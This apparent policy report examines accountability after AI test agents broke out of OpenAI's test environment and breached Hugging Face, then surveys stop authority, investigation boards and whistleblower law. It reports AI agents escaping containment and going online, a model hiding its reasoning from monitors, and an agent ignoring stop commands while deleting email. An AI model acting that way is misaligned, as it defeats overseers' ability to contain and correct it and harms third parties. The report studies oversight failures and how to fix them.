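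OpenAI employees, also unnamed, told the paper that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. They said Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The article does not identify Brockman or Stuckey as recipients of the emails.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and recognises "a need to move faster". In the reply the paper printed, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with executives.

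Outside researchers who gave their names describe a similar reception. When the security company Hacktron showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey called the lengths it had gone to "pretty sad", though he later apologised and OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward. A researcher at another group said his report of a serious flaw stalled until he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly. These complaints make it more believable that OpenAI responded badly to warnings, but they concern its ordinary computer security and are not evidence about how it monitored tests.

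A general warning about monitoring is also weaker evidence of danger than seeing agents go online. Executives of a large company probably hear many warnings that come to nothing, and people remember the ones that came true. But if the account is accurate, these executives had authority over the schedule, which the on-call staff may have lacked, and they responded to a safety concern by citing a release date. Thompson's standard requires only that they should have expected badly monitored tests to go wrong in some such way. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicted that the story would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit.

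OpenAI did act on staff concerns later. On 28 September it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns, Frenkel and colleagues report. By then the company was under intense public scrutiny.

### A monitor that would have raised the alarm

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In the technical report, it blames a rare combination of impossible test tasks, models that kept working on them for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own tasks. One of its main remedies is software that reads the models' written reasoning and actions and pages staff if it finds something dangerous. OpenAI claims its current system, if it had been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

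That would have been useful, since a day is long enough to stop a test. But OpenAI worked this out afterwards, and it used what it had learned from the incident to make its reviews of past runs better at finding such behaviour. If the live monitor benefited from the same improvements, it should do well on this attack, so its result is weaker evidence of how it would do on a different one.

OpenAI also had much earlier warnings. The May observation came about 46 days before the breach, the June alert 14 days before, and the July outage about six days before. Another alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test.

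The new procedure partly addresses this. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff established that the activity was real and let it continue. The new rule would have required them to pause the test, provided the monitor rated the alert as severe.

An episode on 20 September suggests the rule may be hard to comply with. An agent in a training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Nobody has tested the allegation in court. If it is true and the 30-minute rule covered this run, the response took about four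 times as long as OpenAI's rule allowed, less than a month after the company published it.

The monitor also depends on models writing down their reasoning honestly. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) noted that the company had described its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable". OpenAI had also disclosed signs that the model hid its reasoning when it detected that it was being monitored. A monitor that would have caught the July agents may therefore miss later ones.

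### The argument over "rogue" agents

OpenAI says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is accurate, and it matters for crimes that require intent. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the conclusions that companies and officials draw from it. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" make ordinary safeguard failures look like the acts of an independent machine.

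They describe 64 days of such failures, from the late-May observation to the discovery of the last running copy on 29 July. They think investigators should first ask who designed the tests and who decided to continue them. Investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved risk "building the company's defense for it", because that question makes the incident look too strange for anyone to have foreseen.

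Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said the story that the agents went rogue was convenient for OpenAI because it absolves the company while making its models look extremely powerful. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, worried that such hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this. None of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's builders had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and its training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. OpenAI had therefore chosen, or could have checked, each part of the combination it calls rare and unexpected.

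Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues overstate their case in places. They describe the June alert as "overridden", although OpenAI reports only that staff advised against stopping the test. They also write that the May team took no action to shut anything down, which OpenAI neither confirms nor denies in its report. Their claim that there is no evidence these agents "could not be controlled" is true if control means switching them off, which OpenAI eventually did. It is much less convincing if control means keeping them contained while they run, because agents were online again a day after the July restart despite the repairs, and another model got past new safeguards in September.

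The model's behaviour is also evidence about management. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, told the New York Times that the company had very bad security and sloppy training that led models to behave this way. If he is right, an inquiry has to study the model's behaviour to find out which training decisions produced it. It can do so without blaming the model, as long as it also asks who made those decisions and what they knew.

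Asking only which person failed can also mislead an inquiry. The easiest human mistake to find in OpenAI's report is the advice its on-call staff gave on 27 June. Blaming only those employees would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although they had not designed the test, trained the model or set the release schedule.

### Decisions missing from the reports

OpenAI's report ends with a list of key technical events, many timed to the minute. The list includes the 19 July alert but not the May observation or the June alert. The main text's only description of the restart is "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7". OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, what evidence they had that the repairs would work, or whether anyone objected. It also does not mention the emails to executives.

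It is reasonable to leave out the names of junior staff, since this protects them from public blame, but OpenAI could still have described each decision by role, as an accident investigator would, and stated each role's authority. It now plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity and approving restarts, which suggests these were not clear enough in July.

The outside investigation did not fill these gaps. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine the models' behaviour. Jackson and Ford report that the two organisations sent three researchers, who had six days. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine. Jackson and Ford say these were 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune (2026) says 7 to 13 July. Both ranges exclude the May observation, and Fortune's also excludes the June advice and the response to the outage. According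 to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, METR acknowledged that the researchers had not covered how effective the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation were.

Whether OpenAI has admitted fault also depends on the wording. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but The Straits Times reports that the company said they *should* have. With "should", OpenAI would be admitting that it failed, not just that it had a chance to act sooner. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices behind its response, so it may explain more later.

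### Incidents that outsiders found first

People cannot demand an explanation for an incident they do not know about. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, but it has been slower to disclose other incidents. Nolan (2026) reports that another group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, in events much like those of July. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

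California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The complaint mentions alleged incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and the software library RubyGems. Late notice delays organisations like these in searching their records for an intrusion and warning people whose data may be at risk.

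According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the July break-in, because OpenAI never released it.

### Who has answered for the breach

In early November, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general were looking into the incident, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had their own inquiries.

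On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco, accusing them of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safeguards, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Bonta called the attack a foreseeable result of a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA* reports.

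OpenAI replied that it had been thorough and transparent. It cited its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together pay at most $400,000, and the order would matter much more to OpenAI than the money. The total could be far higher if the court counts violations another way. Both defendants are organisations, so even a complete victory for California would not establish whether a particular executive or employee was at fault.

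No executive is publicly known to have lost a job or been penalized over the decisions that preceded the breach. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the breach. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property.

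Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues call it "telling" that OpenAI fired researchers who had raised alarms, but the reason for the firings is still disputed. The three fired researchers also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. The firings could have that effect even if OpenAI's stated reason is true, because most of those colleagues cannot check it.

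## Giving reviewers the means and authority to stop a system

OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test in June, and it is still unclear whether they could have stopped it themselves. Staff at NaviHealth and Centrelink could object, but only to people with reasons to keep the system running. Carmakers, airlines and NASA have spent decades trying to give people in similar positions more power. Researchers have mostly measured whether these efforts change behavior, which is easier to measure than whether they prevent accidents.

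### Stop authority

*Stop authority* is a recognised power to halt a system at once, without a superior's permission. The best-known example comes from Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who notices a fault pulls the andon cord, which lights a sign and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's section, then stops automatically unless the leader has solved the problem.

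The worker therefore doesn't have to prove that a stop is necessary. She reports a problem, and the line stops unless someone solves it. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the debt notices kept going out unless a doubter could persuade someone senior to stop them.

Oil platforms and building sites often have a looser version, a written policy that any worker may stop unsafe work. Many workers don't use it. SHRM, an American association for human-resources managers, says their reasons include being new to the job, intimidation, and pressure from colleagues who have always done the work a certain way. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation. *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017) concludes that the schemes work differently from how the industries describe them, but it draws on interviews with six employees in western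 Canada, too few to show how common this is.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a water utility where stopping work was easy. Havinga spent three months there and went out with six of its repair crews. Workers who were alone on a job handed over all or part of it to another crew almost half the time, usually because it needed different tools, more people or more time than was left in the shift. They told the dispatcher what the job required and didn't have to convince anyone.

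The utility's safety checklists had much less effect. Havinga saw only one checklist lead to a stop, on a job beside a railway that required a trained observer. When crews thought an item was impossible to meet, they carried on, because the next crew would have faced the same conditions. People seem to stop more readily when someone else can then do the job better. A reviewer who can reject a score but has nobody to pass the case to is more like a crew that can't meet a checklist item.

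This evidence comes from one organisation, and crews mostly stopped to get the job done efficiently, not because of danger. They were also less willing to stop when customers had no water or no other crew was free. A hospital or insurer should expect the same reluctance when a stop would leave people waiting.

Stop-work policies can also shift responsibility to workers. Many require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and Havinga and colleagues note that this can make the worker accountable if there is an accident. A human reviewer who has a button to stop an AI system, but would lose her job for using it, is open to the same blame.

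The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has tried to adapt stop authority to automated decisions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends giving reviewers a formal power to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. A case from Poland shows why reviewers need protection from reprisal. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much help each received. Advisers could officially override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

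Even without a ban, people may not use their authority against their employer's interests. EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put the company's interests first, even when nobody had stated them.

The stop control also has to work. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who let an AI agent sort her email. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she sent stop commands from her phone, so she had to shut down the program by hand. Her commands could work only if the agent followed them. A safer control would cut off the agent's access to the mailbox, and the deployer would regularly test how long that takes.

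### Training people to challenge a superior

A reviewer may have the power to stop a system but hesitate to contradict someone senior. The aviation industry learned this from accidents such as the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. As a KLM captain began his take-off, his flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway. The captain said it had, and nobody questioned him further.

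Airlines responded with *crew resource management*, which is training in communication, leadership and teamwork. Junior crew members practise stating a concern and repeating it more firmly if the captain ignores it, and captains practise inviting objections. The law now requires this training for airline crews.

Crew resource management training changes what people do, at least in the short term. Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of the training and found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as the courses intended, but they could not establish whether it made airlines safer. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations, but these measured reactions, attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, not accidents. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*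 (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) examined accidents in US naval aviation from 1997 to 2007. It found that aviators valued the training and knew its content, but there was no good evidence that the training had affected the accident rate.

The training may still be useful. Serious accidents are rare, so a fall from two in a decade to one could easily be chance. If every crew has had the training, researchers also have no untrained crews for comparison.

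The larger problem with assertiveness training for AI reviewers is that their hesitation is often not the cause of the failure. NaviHealth's case managers spoke up, but others overruled them. An assertiveness course would have helped them little, and a company could later cite it as proof that they knew how to object. Havinga and colleagues point to research showing that the listener and the organisation's policies also affect whether people speak up. Training the managers who receive objections may therefore be more useful, and EDPS recommends refresher courses on oversight for top management.

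### An authority outside the schedule

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, an inquiry criticised NASA's "silent safety" system for lacking staff, independence and authority. The board that investigated the later loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA's safety offices still depended on money from the projects they checked, so a project could limit how much checking it received. The board had expected to find a much stronger system.

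Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority with several powers that had belonged to the shuttle programme:

- It alone would grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a technical requirement.
- It would decide what counted as an anomaly.
- It would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

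NASA headquarters would fund the independent technical authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A manager with a launch date benefits from a waiver immediately, while the added risk is usually small and may never cause harm. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

NASA first gave this authority to individual experts. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reports that by May 2005, NASA's chief engineer, Rex Geveden, had delegated his power to 44 of them. They could make safety decisions without his consent, and NASA paid them from separate accounts. The next year a new administrator began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments.

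NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that under the revised system, engineers with technical authority still had separate funding, and engineering managers, not project managers, appraised their work. Their decisions on whether to waive agency-wide requirements were binding unless someone higher up reversed them. But a project could change requirements it had set for itself. For example, if NASA required a safety factor of 2 for a tank and the project chose 2.5 as a precaution, the project could return to 2 without approval but needed approval to go lower.

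On other matters, a project manager who had informed the next level up could go ahead "at risk" while a technical authority's objection was still under review. That makes the objection much weaker if the decision is hard to reverse. An unresolved dispute went to NASA's Administrator, who was also responsible for the agency's schedule and budget.

One of NASA's management councils reviewed the system in 2018 and kept both its structure and its independent funding, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). Outsiders were less sure about the wider reforms after Columbia. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, in *Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, warned that judging NASA's response one recommendation at a time could give too favourable an impression.

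The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been 68%.

Safety teams at AI companies have generally had less formal power than the Columbia board wanted. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leaders made the decisions, and its board could reverse those decisions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave decisions about releasing a model jointly to the chief executive and a designated officer. Neither document described a safety budget that the chief executive could not cut.

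Whether advice stops a release depends on leaders who also set the release dates. In September, OpenAI withheld a model after its researchers raised concerns. EDPS describes a case in which advisers had less influence. In 2020, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

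An AI company could copy the Columbia board's approach by letting a safety team refuse exceptions to the company's testing rules and having the company's directors set that team's budget and pay. The chief executive could still appeal to the directors, but would have to do so before the test or release went ahead.

### Limits on workload

A reviewer with the authority to stop a system also needs time to use it. The EDPS recommends capping the number of cases per shift, assigning no other duties during oversight work, and providing breaks after demanding decisions. Uber's four-hour limit for test drivers after the Tempe crash had a similar purpose.

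American laboratories follow stricter rules. Staff who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer may check at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to check that many, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each staff member based on measured performance and reassess it every six months. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases staff judged normal.

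In the invented office, the reviewer has 90 seconds for each case. If she had 4.8 minutes, she could check about 94 of the 300 daily cases, so the office would need just over three reviewers to check them all. It could instead send her only the 94 cases with the greatest risk of harm, but then errors in the other 206 would reach people unchecked unless someone sampled those cases.

A limit can easily become a formality if managers set it at the number of cases staff already process, or treat the maximum as a target. More time per case doesn't guarantee better checks. In the experiment with emissions figures, people who caught an error had spent no longer on it than people who missed it. The laboratory rule is better designed than a simple quota because it ties each person's limit to how many mistakes that person makes.

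### Records of disagreement

People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* says companies usually record the final decision but not whether a person disagreed with the AI. It suggests counting how often people overruled the system over six months and finding out what happened after each one. This could reveal a pattern of errors that no single reviewer can see and show whether anyone dares to object.

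A high approval rate can come from careful reviewers as well as careless ones. One executive says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that a 99% approval rate probably means people are rubber-stamping, but if only one case in a hundred is wrong, as in the invented office, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 99%. In 95% of cases, Spanish police followed a system that scores the risk of domestic violence, and EDPS rightly treats that figure as a reason to look closer, not as proof of carelessness.

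Comparing reviewers who handle similar cases is more informative, because the careless colleague in the invented office would reject far fewer results than the careful reviewer. But a reviewer who rejects results at random could reject as many as the careful one, so the office must also check whether the rejections were right.

It could also plant two fictional cases with known errors in each day's work. After 20 days, the careful reviewer would have caught about 24 of the 40 and the careless one about 4. Airport security staff already work with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, which EDPS recommends as a way to keep people alert. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases, so the office would have to keep changing them.

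The software should record each disagreement automatically. In the emissions experiment, people objected less when objecting required extra typing, so making reviewers fill out a long form would discourage them from objecting.

### A named owner for each workflow

If several departments influence a system, each may assume another is responsible for it. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro. She wants each important AI workflow to have an owner with the power to change or suspend it. Such an owner could have been asked in early July whether OpenAI was ready to restart its tests.

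An owner also has to decide what overall results the system may produce. Huang points out that a person might approve 47 steps by an agent without noticing that together they lead to a disaster. An owner could prevent some such disasters by setting a limit in advance, such as a rule that the agent may never delete the only copy of a database.

The evidence for named owners is mostly the opinion of executives, many of whom sell software. Naming an owner can also create another moral crumple zone if the company picks a middle manager who has neither the money to hire reviewers nor the power to switch off the system. An owner whose bonus depends on the number of cases processed has the conflict of interest that the Columbia board wanted to remove. The owner should therefore be able to stop the system, but other people should be able to stop it too.

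### Protected objections

Reviewers need a way to raise some objections without going through the system's owner. An internal hotline is little help if its reports end up with the managers they criticise, as Sandra Palmen's memorandum did.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to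 the person who reported a concern.

The act sets a high threshold by defining a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The OpenAI team that saw agents going online in May might not have been able to show such a risk. The act also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, so it may do little for the three employees OpenAI dismissed. A broader California law protects employees in any industry who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or a superior.

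In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. A person can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. A claims reviewer can't yet report a breach of the act's oversight duties for high-risk systems, because those duties don't apply until December 2027, but she could report a breach of data protection law.

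These laws mainly offer a remedy after retaliation. An employee may still lose her job and spend years proving why. That is a good reason to give her a way to halt a harmful decision before she needs to become a whistleblower.

### From a doubtful score to a halted decision

Suppose an insurer's program predicts that a patient can leave a nursing home after 17 days. On day 16, a claims reviewer sees that the patient still needs daily infusions. The time limits below are invented to show how the remedies could work together.

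| When | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Reviewer | Presses "hold"; the insurer keeps paying, and the software saves the file and the prediction |
| Within four hours | Second reviewer | Judges the file without seeing the prediction or the first reviewer's opinion |
| Within a day | Physician with no cost target | Settles any disagreement and gives written reasons |
| The same day | Insurer | Cancels the refusal if the hold succeeds, and tells the first reviewer the result either way |
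| Within a week | Named owner | Checks similar cases, then suspends the program for patients on infusions or explains in writing why not |
| If the owner doesn't act | Reviewer | Goes to a safety officer who can suspend the program, or to the regulator |

Most importantly, payment continues during the hold, because the insurer would otherwise save money by delaying. The second reviewer works without seeing the prediction for the same reason that some radiologists first read a scan without the AI's result.

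The insurer must also leave holds out of any productivity target. If it told case managers to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, as NaviHealth reportedly did, the reviewer would have a strong reason not to place a hold. The regulator could check for this by comparing the number of holds before and after a target changed.

### Costs, false alarms and extra checkers

Stopping a system can create extra work and delays. Water crews disliked leaving a job once they had dug a hole, because someone had to fill it in or keep the public away from it. Suspending a hospital's scan program could delay urgent diagnoses. The deployer should therefore plan a fallback, such as sending scans to a radiologist in order of arrival, and let reviewers hold one case without stopping the whole system.

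Holding a single case often costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. If an extra day in the nursing home costs $400 and sending a patient home too early does $10,000 of harm, a one-day hold is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 4%. EDPS concludes that a system is unfit for use if reviewers need to intervene constantly. The cost of stopping such a system is part of the cost of having deployed it.

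False alarms are a harder problem. EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a system in case it later proves right. But if a system has a 4% chance of error, 24 of every 25 holds would be unnecessary, and each would still have been a sensible decision. Managers should judge a hold by what the reviewer knew at the time. The water utility did something similar. Workers there knew that colleagues had stopped because of fatigue without being punished.

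Reviewers can't be protected for objecting at random. If the reviewer in the invented office held 5% of the correct cases, she would create about 15 needless holds a day while catching fewer than two errors, and colleagues would soon stop taking her holds seriously. The pattern would appear in her record within days. The office should first find out whether she needs training or the program displays its results badly.

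Adding a second reviewer can also dilute responsibility if each relies on the other, as the offices behind Robodebt did. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second helps, but both may still check less carefully because they know someone else is checking.

It is safer to give an added reviewer sole authority over a decision. The Columbia board recommended making one body the only source of waivers, so that that body's engineers could not assume someone else would refuse an unsafe waiver.

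## Investigations and sanctions that reach designers and managers

Even a reviewer with enough time and a working stop button will let some errors through. If an error does serious harm, someone has to find out why it happened, and someone may also have to decide on a punishment. American transport investigators look for the cause but do not decide on punishment.

### Finding causes without assigning fault

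The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress*, 2025). It can subpoena evidence, but it can't fine anyone or force a company to follow its recommendations.

Congress also provided, in a statute available on govinfo, that no part of an NTSB accident report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over that accident. Witnesses may speak more freely if their answers can't lead to an official finding that is used against them in court. Jurors also have to weigh the evidence themselves instead of deferring to a well-known agency.

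The rule also helps defendants. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, families sued and wanted to use the NTSB's report to support claims that included punitive damages. United and General Electric, which made the engine, asked the judge to keep the entire report from the jury, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991).

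Lawyers can still get some use out of an investigation. According to CSH Law's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court*, courts exclude the NTSB's opinion on probable cause and admit at most the factual portions of its report. In a case about a helicopter company, however, a federal court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, although the other side argued that factual information was admissible (Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*).

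The statute covers only suits for damages. It doesn't stop a regulator, a prosecutor or a company's directors from acting on an investigation's report, so an investigation that assigns no blame can still lead to punishment.

The NTSB depends on manufacturers for technical knowledge, which gives manufacturers an advantage. AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, written by a lawyer for an association of pilots, argues that aircraft and engine makers routinely take part in investigations and comment on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely do. The author is not neutral, but an AI investigation would have the same imbalance. The developer would be there to explain its own logs, and the reviewer might first learn what they contained from the finished report. Investigators could reduce the imbalance by letting the reviewer or her representative comment on a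 draft.

### Proposals for an AI incident investigator

No American agency investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates transport accidents. Companies largely investigate their own incidents, which critics say gives them too much control, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Two bills introduced in 2026 would create an investigating board, and two others would require developers to report incidents to an existing department.

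| Bill | Who would investigate or receive reports | Powers over evidence | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Department of Commerce | Developers must report within seven days of discovering dangerous activity | House, June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Developers must report within 15 days and preserve forensic records | House, July |
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | An independent board of five | Subpoenas | Senate, September |
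| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Rules on access to information | House, November |

The Senate bill, from the Democrat Ed Markey, proposes the board most like the NTSB. The president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them. The board would have to publish its findings, and it could study near misses as well as completed attacks. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that people could report near misses voluntarily and anonymously. Such a system is meant for events like the one in May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents going online before the serious harm occurred.

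Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, sponsored by a Republican and a Democrat, the board would need a majority vote to open a case and could not enforce anything. Accounts of the bill differ on liability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board's reviews "would not assign civil or criminal liability", which only means that the board wouldn't act as a court. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a broader protection, under which nobody would face liability based on the findings. If courts read the act that way, an executive could argue that a damning report must not be used against her at all.

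Both boards would deal with cyber incidents, so they would not investigate why an insurer stopped paying for Frances Walter's nursing home or how a hospital's quota led to a missed tumour. Outside organisations keep databases of other AI failures, such as wrongful arrests after a false facial match, but the Federation of American Scientists considers these databases too limited in scope and reliability for government use.

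The reporting bills have gaps as well. Lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. But the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) also describes a duty to preserve forensic records. That duty is more promising, because investigators cannot establish who approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July if nobody kept the messages.

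An earlier board showed that investigators can hold management responsible without the power to punish. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which grew out of a 2021 executive order, was the subject of a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The board had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it blamed an intrusion into Microsoft's email service on a series of avoidable mistakes and an inadequate security culture, and called on the company's chief executive and directors to fix that culture. Microsoft had cooperated, but another company might not. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in the middle of another inquiry. A board created by statute would be harder to shut down.

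By early December 2026 none of the four bills had become law. Like the AI Agent Accountability Act, they will all lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats plan their own investigations of AI companies, while Republicans complain that federal agencies aren't enforcing existing law.

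A new bipartisan group of House members also wants to assess the causes of AI failures quickly, using its members' contacts in industry and intelligence (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This could give Congress an early explanation, but people in industry can choose what to tell their contacts.

### The line between error and recklessness

Many airlines and hospitals decide what to do about the people involved in a failure under a policy called *just culture*, which protects honest error from punishment but not recklessness or intentional harm. The psychologist James Reason set out the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He rejected punishing every error, because staff would then hide their mistakes, and also a general amnesty, because staff would see dangerous colleagues going unpunished.

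A common version, associated with the safety consultant David Marx, sorts conduct into three kinds. An *error* is an unintended slip or misjudgment, and the manager should console the person. *At-risk behaviour* is taking a shortcut without seeing the risk, or believing the risk is justified, and the manager should coach the person. *Recklessness* is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and it may deserve punishment.

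Reason proposed a series of questions to tell such cases apart. Did the person intend the act, and the harm? Was she drunk or ill? Did she knowingly break a procedure, and if so, was the procedure workable? If she broke no procedure, he applied Neil Johnston's *substitution test*, which compares her with an imagined colleague who has similar training and experience and knows only what she knew at the time. If the colleague would probably have done the same, blaming her achieves little and can hide a fault in the system.

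Suppose the reviewer in the invented office, who has 90 seconds for each of her 300 daily cases, approves a wrong output.

| What she did | How Reason's questions apply | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file and missed an error that looked like a correct result | No broken procedure, so the substitution test decides | No punishment; find out how often colleagues miss such errors |
| Skipped a required two-minute comparison, as everyone there does | The procedure was unworkable, because 300 comparisons take ten hours | Change the quota or the procedure |
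| Noticed two figures that didn't match and approved the case so that she could leave early | She knew of the risk and had no good reason to take it | Possibly discipline |

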